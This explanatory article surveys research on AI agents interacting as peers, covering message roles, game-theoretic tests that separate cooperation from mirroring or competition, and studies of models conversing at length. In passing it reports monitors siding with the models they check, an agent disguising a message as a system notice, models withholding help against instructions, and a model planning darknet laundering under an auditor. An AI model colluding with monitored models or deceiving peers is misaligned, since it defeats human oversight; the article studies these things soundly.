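# Peer-to-peer interaction between AI systems: cooperation, mimicry and competition, and what pressure changes

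## What is peer-to-peer interaction between AI systems?

Peer-to-peer interaction between AI systems is when AI agents deal with one another directly, with no person relaying their messages and no agent in charge of the others. Two agents may negotiate a price for different clients, share a server, or edit the same codebase. Much of this behaviour looks like cooperation, but it can have other causes. An agent may repeat its partner's words or last move whether or not this serves its own goal (mirroring), adopt a behaviour because other agents show it (imitation), or choose as another agent does because both run on the same model (correlated choice). Competing agents can also look cooperative for as long as cooperating benefits them. These causes tend to lead to different behaviour under pressure, when agents run short of a resource, have incompatible goals, or deal with an agent that lies.

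### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing and then trains it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. An agent consists of a model and software that runs it in a loop. When the model's output includes a command, the software executes it and feeds the result back in as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals, and lists memory, planning, tools and ways of acting as what the software adds to the model. It compares the model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible without determining it. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave quite differently, so an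 experimental result applies to the model and its set-up together.

The context is everything the model has available when it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier commands. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. If someone starts forty instances of one model, they all share the numbers that training fixed, but none can read another's context unless someone gives them a channel. Human colleagues offer no close parallel, because two instances respond to the same text more similarly than twins would, yet may have no information about each other.

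Most current systems divide the context into labelled slots. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four for the chat format: system, user, assistant and tool. The system slot holds the system prompt, where the person or company deploying the agent writes its instructions, persona and limits on its conduct. The user slot holds input from outside, the assistant slot holds the model's own earlier outputs, and the tool slot holds the results of its commands. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that bargain with each other, used a system prompt that gave the agent's identity, the date, an order to maximise a "utility score", and the agent's objective. The prompt ended with the rule that determined the score, under a heading with an instruction not to reveal it.

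### What one agent receives from another

When one agent sends text to another, the software between them has to assign that text a role in the conversation, usually the one used for a human user's words. The application assigns this role, not the model. OpenAI (2024) described the user role as covering input from end users or, as a catch-all, any data that a developer wants to supply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, likewise defines a user by position in the conversation, regardless of what kind of entity occupies that position.

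When two instances, A and B, talk to each other, A's messages are labeled as the assistant's in A's context, and B's are labeled as the user's. In B's context, the labels are reversed. Each instance therefore sees the format of a person talking to an assistant, with itself as the assistant. Developers train models largely for that arrangement, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that this training may itself cause over-accommodation and role drift when both parties are machines. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Collaboration Gap* while building a test in which two agents each hold half of a maze. Messages that appear to come from a user can cause sycophancy, the habit of agreeing in order to please, so the researchers added a short prefix to each message to mark it as another agent's.

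Other experiments pass along more or less than this, which affects what their results can show. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's system message contains its role and private facts, and each round's user message contains its peers' latest messages, each with a number showing how much weight it carries. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), the agent receives only a peer's name and final answer, without the peer's reasoning or the passage the peer had read, even though the instructions invite the agent to incorporate that reasoning. If an agent in this setup switches to its peer's answer, the peer's argument can't be why.

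Agents outside the laboratory also learn little about each other from their messages. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is an open standard that lets agents from different developers exchange information without access to each other's internal state. It gives every message one of two roles, "user" or "agent". The receiving agent can judge a message by little except its wording and this label. It cannot inspect the sender's instructions or check the reason for its request. A sender can also phrase a message to look like an official system notice, as one agent did in an experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026).

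### Tool, subordinate and peer

An agent can stand to another agent in at least three relations, and only the last is the subject here.

An AI agent can use another agent as a tool, much as it would use a search engine. It sends a well-defined request, gets back an answer or a file, and has no further dealings with the other agent. It can also direct the other agent as a subordinate. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a root agent that spawns a tree of subagents, all with the same model and tools as the request that started them. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude instance that directs subagents acts as their operator or user, so they treat its messages as instructions, while it treats their outputs as information, not as instructions it must follow.

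A peer has its own task and no authority over the first agent. The constitution's example is a negotiation in which two agents act for different people, and both agents may well be Claude. Claude should be courteous so long as the other agent is, but it does not have to follow that agent's instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it turns hostile. Whether a system is a peer depends on the situation, since the same model can fill all three positions at different times.

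Some products include agents that are somewhere between peers and subordinates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers both subagents and "agent teams", which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* compares. Subagents return results to their caller, though some can also message each other. Teammates have fully independent contexts, write directly to each other's mailboxes and claim work from a shared list. But one session leads the team, assigns tasks and can ask a teammate to shut down, which the teammate can refuse with an explanation. Agent teams are experimental and off by default.

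Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported that agents work together efficiently insofar as they can treat each other as tool calls, with defined inputs and outputs. According to the paper, they "currently stumble" in treating each other as distinct, long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy between them. This should be harder because a peer, unlike a tool call, is still there after it answers, pursues goals that the other agent may have to infer, and can change its behaviour in response to what that agent does. The claim rests on Anthropic's experiments with its own models, often with several copies of one model in the same run, so it is better evidence about Claude in mid-2026 than about agents in general. Anthropic expects agents from mixed backgrounds to behave in more varied ways than those it tested.

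### Where researchers observe peers

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of setting. The first is free conversation, in which agents talk with little or no assigned task. Zhang and colleagues cite a virtual village of language-model agents that fell into routines, chatted and organised a Valentine's Day party. Free conversation shows how models tend to behave when nobody directs them, but it produces no score, so someone has to judge from the transcript whether an exchange was cooperative.

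In role-based bargaining, each agent has a role and an interest to pursue. In one scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a customer's agent looks for the best hotel room within a budget while the hotel's agent tries to raise revenue. The researchers chose buying and selling partly because the roles are clear enough that an observer can tell with little doubt when an agent has abandoned its role.

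Repeated games reduce interaction to a few moves with fixed payoffs. For example, Anthropic had agents play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma while exchanging messages. This simplicity allows exact measurement but makes the games very different from ordinary work.

Finally, in shared workspaces, agents act on the same files, machines or queues. In one example, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a common forum, and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Shared workspaces come closest to how companies deploy agents, but so much happens at once that it is harder to trace an outcome to a cause. Some tests fall between the types. The divided maze of Davidson and colleagues is a conversation with an objective score, in which the two agents must agree on every move and neither can gain by deceiving the other.

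### The prisoner's dilemma

The game has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to serve themselves at the partner's cost. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. In the usual version the points are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

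If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than cooperating, because each would average 2.5 points a round.

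Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner can punish defection in later rounds. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. This reasoning fails if both agents know which round is last. Defection in the final round can't be punished, so a purely self-interested agent defects there. Since both will defect in the final round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same logic applies to every earlier round.

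Reciprocity means cooperating on the condition that the partner does too, with later rounds in mind. Its best-known form is tit for tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's previous move. An agent that mirrored its partner with no thought of the future could produce the same moves, which makes results hard to interpret. Language models add a further difficulty because the points are only numbers in a prompt, and an agent has a reason to collect them only to the extent that its instructions or training give it one.

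### Three kinds of pressure

Scarcity, or resource pressure, means too little of something that agents need to finish their tasks or keep operating. Cassel and colleagues built a simple scenario in which one agent has jobs waiting on a shared server, with just enough capacity to complete them before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can make no progress unless the first pauses or cancels some of its jobs. The agents' goals don't otherwise conflict, and a bigger server would remove the problem.

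More capacity does not help when the agents' goals are incompatible. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The program can end up in only one language. Many conflicts are milder. In the hotel scenario of Shekkizhar and colleagues, a more expensive room with a city view may suit the guest and also raise the hotel's profit, so the agents can both gain while still disagreeing about the price.

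Participants are under adversarial pressure when one of them lies to, exploits or manipulates the others. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions, but nobody had warned it that any scout might be unreliable. More cooperation is not obviously better here, since an agent that trusts everyone is the easiest to mislead.

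### Why it matters whether agents cooperate

Some uses of AI systems depend on cooperation between them. Davidson and colleagues expect many future systems to consist of agents that different organisations developed separately, with different information, tools and privileges. These agents will have to reach an understanding as they go, because no one can write a protocol in advance for every situation or force every party to follow it. Cassel and colleagues point to work in which agents already cooperate, including dozens of Claude agents that together formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in a form a computer can check. They also count failures to cooperate as a safety problem. Conflicts can escalate, or each agent can leave a problem for the others. Either can cause harm even when no agent has bad aims.

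Other uses depend on agents not cooperating. Customers are better off when sellers' agents compete on price. Many schemes for controlling AI systems have one model check another's work, and Cassel and colleagues note that the main way these schemes fail is that the monitor sides with the model it monitors. Cooperation against the interests of the people the agents serve, or of third parties, is called collusion. Regard for other agents, a readiness to benefit them without expecting a return, might make collusion more likely, but Cassel and colleagues say nobody has yet established this link in current models.

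The remedy for a cooperative act also depends on its cause. If a monitor approves faulty code because it shares a blind spot with the model that wrote it, a monitor from a different developer might catch the fault. If the monitor was protecting a fellow AI system, using one from a different developer might not help, and hiding who wrote the code could be the better precaution.

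## How can cooperation be told apart from mimicry, imitation and competition?

Suppose two agents play twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperate in every round and exchange friendly messages throughout. At least six explanations fit that transcript. They predict different behaviour if the game changes, so researchers usually distinguish them by changing the game and observing what the agents do. The definitions below are working definitions, since researchers use several of the terms loosely. More than one explanation can apply to the same agent at once.

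### Six explanations of a friendly transcript

The first explanation is mirroring, where an agent copies its partner regardless of its own goal. McGuinness, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*, treat mirroring as one way individuals come to share a goal or perspective. In their simulations, each agent's communication range strongly affected the whole system, and more frequent mirroring made the effect larger. An agent may even drop its assigned role and speak from its partner's, which researchers call echoing.

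Imitation is broader, because an agent can copy anyone it observes, including agents it never deals with. It may adopt a behaviour just because others show it (mimicry-driven imitation) or because the behaviour brought them rewards (success-driven imitation). *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that most theoretical studies of how cooperation spreads assume success-driven imitation, in which players compare their neighbours' rewards and adopt the strategy of those who received more. This assumption is only partly true of people, since the same review reports that imitation alone leaves up to 38% of strategic changes unexplained. A group of success-driven imitators will look cooperative only as long as its cooperators receive the highest rewards.

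Two AI systems' choices can be correlated without either system influencing the other. For example, two instances of one model, given the same prompt, may both cooperate because they process the same input in the same way.

Similarity can also give an agent a reason to cooperate, if the agent knows about it. With the payoffs from the previous section (5, 3, 1 and 0), suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability *s*. The expected payoff is 3*s* for cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) for defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory rejects it because the agent's choice does not cause the partner's, while evidential decision theory accepts it because the choice is evidence of what the partner will do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their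 Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested cooperated more as a stated similarity score rose, and that self-interest was prominent in the models' written reasoning.

Cassel and colleagues define regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others "for their own sake", whether or not those others are useful. An agent with regard cooperates without expecting anything in return, whereas a self-interested reciprocator cooperates to gain from later rounds.

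An agent competes when it acts to do better than another, even if this doesn't increase its own payoff. Competition is easy to confuse with ordinary self-interest because both often lead to the same move in the prisoner's dilemma. They lead to different choices when the game is likely to last. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, and the partner copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates can expect 30 points, as can its partner. Against the same partner, an agent that always defects can expect 14 points, and the partner 9. A self-interested agent would therefore choose to cooperate for the higher score, while a competitive agent would defect to finish ahead of its partner.

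### When a mirror and a reciprocator part ways

An agent that mirrors its partner and one that reciprocates look the same while both sides cooperate. To tell them apart, an experimenter can have the agent play against a tit-for-tat program, which copies the agent's previous move, and vary how long the game is likely to last.

Let *d* be the chance that another round follows (*p* in the previous section). The agent has three policies worth considering, which are to always cooperate, to always defect, or to alternate, starting with a defection. Alternating works because a copier retaliates only once for each defection. The agent earns 5 points by defecting. In the next round it cooperates while the copier defects, so the agent earns 0, but the copier cooperates again in the round after that.

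| Policy against a copier | Expected total | At *d* = 0.4 | At *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − *d*) | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Always defect | 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) | 5.67 | 14.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5/(1 − *d*²) | 5.95 | 26.32 |

Cooperating with a copier earns the same as always defecting when *d* is 1/2, but it earns the same as alternating only when 3(1 + *d*) = 5, or *d* = 2/3. So cooperating does at least as well as both alternatives only if *d* is at least 2/3. This threshold is higher than the 1/2 for a partner who defects forever after the first betrayal, because a copier's punishment is milder.

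At *d* = 0.4, a self-interested agent defects in the first round, because permanent defection earns more than cooperation and alternation earns more still. An agent that merely mirrors doesn't take *d* into account. If it opens with cooperation, it and the copier will keep repeating each other's cooperation until the game ends.

Changing the payoffs provides a second test. The threshold of 2/3 is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 − 3) divided by the loss from the copier's retaliation (3 − 0). If the experimenter lowers the 5 to a 4, the threshold falls to 1/3, and a self-interested agent at *d* = 0.4 should now cooperate. An agent whose behaviour changes at the predicted points as both *d* and the payoffs vary is probably responding to incentives. An agent that cooperates throughout isn't necessarily mirroring its partner, though. It may care about its partner, cooperate with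 anyone out of habit, or have ignored the number.

People cooperate less when they are unlikely to meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play against a fixed partner with play against shuffled partners. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Among the open-source models in the study, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, while Llama and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners. This counts against self-interested reciprocity as the explanation for those models' cooperation. It doesn't show that they were mirroring their partners, and the study suggests a strong default towards cooperation. Unlike the human players, the models also had no money at stake.

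### Why matching moves prove little

Two agents can keep making the same move without coordinating, though observers often take this as a sign of coordination. Suppose two instances each cooperate in 90% of rounds, independently of each other. Both cooperate in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds and both defect in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their moves match in 82% of rounds.

Subtracting the match rate expected by chance can fail as a correction when behaviour drifts. Suppose two instances each cooperate 90% of the time in the first half of a game and 10% in the second, because each grows more suspicious as the rounds go by. Each averages 50%, so if they act independently, the correction assumes they will match in half the rounds. They actually match in 82% of rounds in both halves. The extra 32 percentage points arise because both instances can see the round number and change their behaviour with it.

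A better remedy is to compare real pairs with reshuffled ones. The researcher takes two agents from different pairs, lines up their records at the same point in the same task, and measures how well they match. Reshuffling preserves any similarity that comes from the shared model, prompt or stage of the game, but removes any that depends on the particular partner. In the drifting example, reshuffled pairs would also match 82% of the time, so the match in real pairs would not be evidence of coordination.

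Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, applied this method to a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other picks it out from a board of 20 pieces. Human partners usually shorten a long description to a private label, such as "the dinosaur", which works because of their shared history with it. The researchers compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recordings. They built the reshuffled pairs by matching rounds about the same shape from nearly the same point in the session.

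In the human data, the odds of using a shared term were nearly seven times as high for real partners as for reshuffled ones. Among the GPT-5 agents, the average share of turns containing a shared term was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in reshuffled pairs. The agents' high share came from a common vocabulary and long descriptions, but without the reshuffled baseline it would have looked like very close adaptation to a partner. The agents wrote about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) a turn, against about 7 for humans, and their descriptions stayed at roughly 90% of their initial length, while people's fell to about 30%.

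A score so near the maximum leaves real pairs little room to do better, and a finer measure of how often agents reused shared terms did show a modest gap. The agents also had less opportunity to develop a shorthand, because a session stopped as soon as one of them revealed the answer's label. So the result shows that most of the overlap did not depend on the partner, but it does not rule out all adaptation in GPT-5.

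In groups of models, too, it can be hard to tell shared understanding from mimicry. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models proposed short thematic labels for online comments and revised them in turn. The labels grew more alike over the rounds. The researchers ask whether this convergence comes from shared understanding or from lexical mimicry, since either would make the wording overlap more.

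Reshuffling can separate correlated choice from behavior that depends on the partner, but it can't distinguish an agent that mirrors its partner from one that reciprocates, because both respond to what the partner does.

### Measuring coordination in a group

In a larger group no single pair may show much, because each agent's contribution makes sense only alongside those of several others. Information theory offers a way to look for this. Its basic quantity, mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue for splitting the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts:

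total information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Information from two sources is redundant if either source alone provides it, and synergistic if only the two together do. For example, if two people each toss a coin, one result alone gives no information about whether the coins match, but both results together determine it, so all the information is synergistic.

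Riedl and Rosas point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised components can supply only redundant information, so two copies of one model that always make the same move cannot show synergy, however smoothly they interact. For synergy, they need different roles, information or habits. The failure of one contributor can also destroy synergy, whereas redundant information survives in the others.

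*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total keeps swinging above and below the target. They succeed by responding differently, for instance when some make large adjustments and others keep their numbers the same.

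One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next with how well the individual guesses predict it:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *I* is mutual information, *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess minus an equal share of the target. A positive *S* means that the group's error predicts its own future value better than the agents' individual guesses do when their predictive information is added together. Small samples can produce positive values by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle broke the link between guesses and the agents that made them. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

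The experiment used 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Individually, only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test for coordination at the usual 5% level, fewer than a well-calibrated test would pass by chance. Pooling the results of all the groups gave a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The test therefore detected a slight tendency across many groups, but it is of little use for deciding whether a particular group is coordinating. A separate measure of how well three agents together predicted the group's later error was clearly above zero only when the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, but neither predicted success alone.

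These agents never saw one another's guesses, so any coordination had to happen through the shared feedback. The measure also doesn't show whether agents are trying to help each other, since two rival bidders who track each other's offers can be as tightly coupled as two partners.

### Changing one thing at a time

Intervening gives stronger evidence than any statistic computed from a finished transcript. The simplest intervention is to cut the channel between the agents. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store for saving values under names. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one computation, and neither agent could calculate the other's half.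 In one run with GPT-6 Astra, one agent calculated 34 and the other 39, and the correct answer for both was the product, 1,326. Each agent saved its half, checked the store again, found the missing value and submitted the right answer.

When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave every agent a private store with the same interface as the shared one, joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in one version of the experiment, and from 47 of 50 to none in a second, independently built version. The shared store therefore caused the success, but this doesn't show that the agents were cooperating. An agent may have saved its value for its own later use and mistaken its partner's value for something already in the workspace. The researchers leave it to future work to distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate.

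They also warn against counting every contact as influence, and borrow a distinction between signalling, where a message carries information about its sender, and listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. In the same GPT-6 Astra run, a third agent looked up a saved value and got 77, which another agent had stored under the same name. It judged the value incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52, so reading the other agent's result did not change what it did.

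Changing the incentives separates similarity that agents can adjust from similarity that they can't. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. One group had only to give a valid answer, another had to match an unseen counterpart of the same type, and a third had to differ from it. When rewarded for matching, copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The agents couldn't influence each other, so that 27% is correlated choice, which persisted even when it lost them points.

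The table below lists the behaviour that each explanation predicts under six interventions. In every column except competition, the agent has been cooperating with a cooperative partner. Under competition, it would have defected from the start. Mimicry-driven imitation shares a column with mirroring, but an imitating agent follows what most others do rather than what its partner does.

| Intervention | Mirroring | Success-driven imitation | Correlated choice | Self-interested reciprocity | Regard | Competition |
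|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the horizon | Goes on copying | No change until defectors visibly earn more | Both copies change, or neither does | Defects | Goes on cooperating | Defects at any horizon |
| Make defection pay more | Goes on copying | Defects once others profit from it | Both copies change, or neither does | Defects above a threshold | Cooperates unless the cost grows too large | Defects |
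| Script a partner that always cooperates, and say so | Cooperates | Defects if defectors have earned more | Own choice stays the same | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Say that the partner's defection was a forced move | Copies the defection | Ignores the excuse and looks at earnings | Own choice stays the same | Goes on cooperating | Goes on cooperating | Defects |
| Relabel the partner | No change | No change | No change, unless the agent reasons from likeness | Changes if the label alters what it expects later | May change, if regard extends only to some agents | May change, if the label marks a rival |
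| Make help free | Helps a partner that helps | Helps if helpers have done well | Both copies help, or neither does | Helps if a return is possible, otherwise indifferent | Helps | Withholds help |

No single row separates all the explanations, so a convincing experiment needs to combine several. Mirroring and regard predict the same behaviour under a shorter horizon and with a scripted cooperator, but they differ after a forced defection, which a mirror would repeat. Neither an agent with regard nor a reciprocator has a reason to repeat it, since punishment is pointless if the partner could not have acted otherwise. The scripted cooperator separates regard from reciprocity, because a self-interested reciprocator has an incentive to exploit a partner it knows will always cooperate. The experimenter has to tell the agent about the script, because an agent that never defects would never discover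 it.

Relabelling an agent's partner changes only what the agent believes about it, while replacing the partner's model and keeping the label changes how alike the two actually are. If an experiment does both at once, researchers cannot tell favouritism from correlated choice. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies in all their conditions, which is what real likeness would produce. Labels matter more for how favourably an agent regards its partner. For example, Cassel and colleagues found that some models treated recipients from their own family better.

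The last row of the table is the most useful for detecting competition, because an agent that loses nothing by helping has no ordinary reason to refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that some models withheld information they could have sent at no loss to themselves, although their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. An agent might also fail to help because it lacks the skill. To check for this, the researchers had software take over one side of the exchange at a time. When the software sent every request, the agents only had to decide whether to answer, so a shortfall suggested unwillingness. When it sent every answer, the agents only had to ask and then finish their tasks, so a shortfall suggested a lack of skill.

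An agent that is able to help another without lowering its own score, but refuses, may be indifferent rather than competitive. If it cares only about its own score, it has no reason to prefer helping to doing nothing. The evidence for competition is much stronger when an agent gives up some of its own score to hold another back, for instance by choosing 2 points for itself and none for its partner over 3 points each.

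### Motive and stated reasons

These tests can show what an agent's behaviour depends on, but it is harder to establish why the agent behaves that way, especially for regard, whose definition includes a motive. In an example from Cassel and colleagues, a Claude agent shares resources with an agent that can offer nothing in return. The Claude agent might care about the other agent, or it might see sharing as a step towards some larger goal. Similarly, an agent that builds protections for the subject into an experiment might be generally averse to anything that resembles harm. Cassel and colleagues therefore say they measure "apparent" welfare regard, meaning behaviour that is consistent with regard but may have another cause.

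Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may show whether they are cooperating, imitating or competing. Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 of these private thoughts and traced the failures of the less cooperative models to explicit strategic choices. They concede that the reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than determine it, but they take the consistency of the patterns across runs as a sign that the thoughts capture something real. Consistency is weak support for this, since a model could produce the same rationalisation every time.

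Ballestero and colleagues found evidence that a model's reasoning can change without much change in its choices. They told some models that the other player was an identical copy and others that it was "another person". This considerably changed what the models wrote about their counterpart, but on average it had little effect on their answers. A reader of the reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the partner's identity mattered. Reasoning could also lead a reader to underestimate its influence. When Claude Opus 4.8 dealt with another Claude in the experiments of Cassel and colleagues, it acknowledged a bias in 10% of cases and denied one in 3%, and in most transcripts it did not mention the recipient's identity. For every model except Kimi K3, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning.

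Cassel and colleagues think other methods might detect genuine regard, such as interpretability, which examines the computations inside a model, and experiments that test what a model would have done if one fact had been different. They did not use these methods in their study.

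## What happens when two models talk to each other at length?

Two models that talk at length without a task usually settle into a narrow pattern, such as repeating a phrase, exchanging thanks or saying goodbye over and over. Which pattern they settle into seems to depend more on the models than on the opening subject. Giving each model a task tends to keep the conversation on topic, but one may still start speaking in its partner's role.

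### Conversations without a task

In the simplest version of the experiment, the models have no instructions. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B. A base model has gone through only the first stage of training, so it continues text but has not learned to act as an assistant. Each conversation began with one of 50 sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers. Mistral continued the sentence for up to 50 tokens, Llama continued Mistral's text, and the two alternated until each had written 25 messages. Each model received only the other's latest output.

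In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into a loop. One conversation began with a sentence about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. It then turned into a list of places the narrator likes to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office. From there, both models produced much the same sentences. Once a loop started, it generally lasted to the end. Some of the other 15 conversations drifted far from their subject, occasionally jumping suddenly into computer code or numerical data.

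Maiti and colleagues measured the distance between consecutive outputs in four ways. The simplest is the Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of words *A* and *B* in two outputs:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, "I like to go to the local bank" and "I like to go to the local library" contain eight different words between them and share six, so their distance is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A measure based on BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words as well as single words. Neither measure recognises a paraphrase. To compare meanings, the researchers used software that turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is

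*D* = 1 − (*s*₁ · *s*₂) / (‖*s*₁‖ ‖*s*₂‖)

and is zero when they point in exactly the same direction. The fourth measure tracks changes in how naturally each output follows the one before. The researchers counted a conversation as converged when the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row, and cosine distance gave the clearest signal. They chose the cutoffs to match conversations they had labelled by hand, so the automatic method is not an independent check on the count of 35.

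This set-up makes loops likely. Each model saw only the last message, so nothing in its context showed that the conversation was repeating itself. The 50-token limit also cut sentences off midway. The experiment shows that loops can arise between different models that weren't trained as assistants, but the 70% rate is a poor guide to how often loops occur between agents that keep a record of the conversation.

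Anthropic found a more elaborate pattern in Claude Opus 4, a model trained as an assistant. The model's system card (May 2025), a report on tests before release, describes connecting two instances with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

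Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points. Anthropic had not trained the model for this behaviour. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, an Anthropic researcher recalled reading the transcripts and finding that nearly all of them went through the same stages in the same order.

When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual phase. So at least part of the drift comes from making two models continue after they have reached a natural end. But Claude Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role. In one of these tests, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model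 began by planning a darknet network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with lines that read like Zen verse.

### Newer models and mixed pairs

The spiritual ending has since disappeared from Claude models, but their conversations still tend to decline into minimal or circular exchanges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports 200 self-conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude. In one, the instances wrote a sonnet together and agreed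 to let the next symbol be the last word, but kept exchanging farewells.

The subjects also changed from model to model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Claude Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's centred on the conversation itself. According to Anthropic, the instances opened some conversations by inventing a small task for themselves, but drifted away from it within a few turns.

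Conversations between models from other developers settle on different subjects. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 drifted into engineering. In one excerpt, they were refining version 3.1 of a "Growth Contract", a template for planning a career. Each copy asked the other for the personal details needed to fill it in, and neither had any to give. Both behaved like an assistant waiting for its user, which is understandable because the software presents each copy's messages to the other as if they came from a user.

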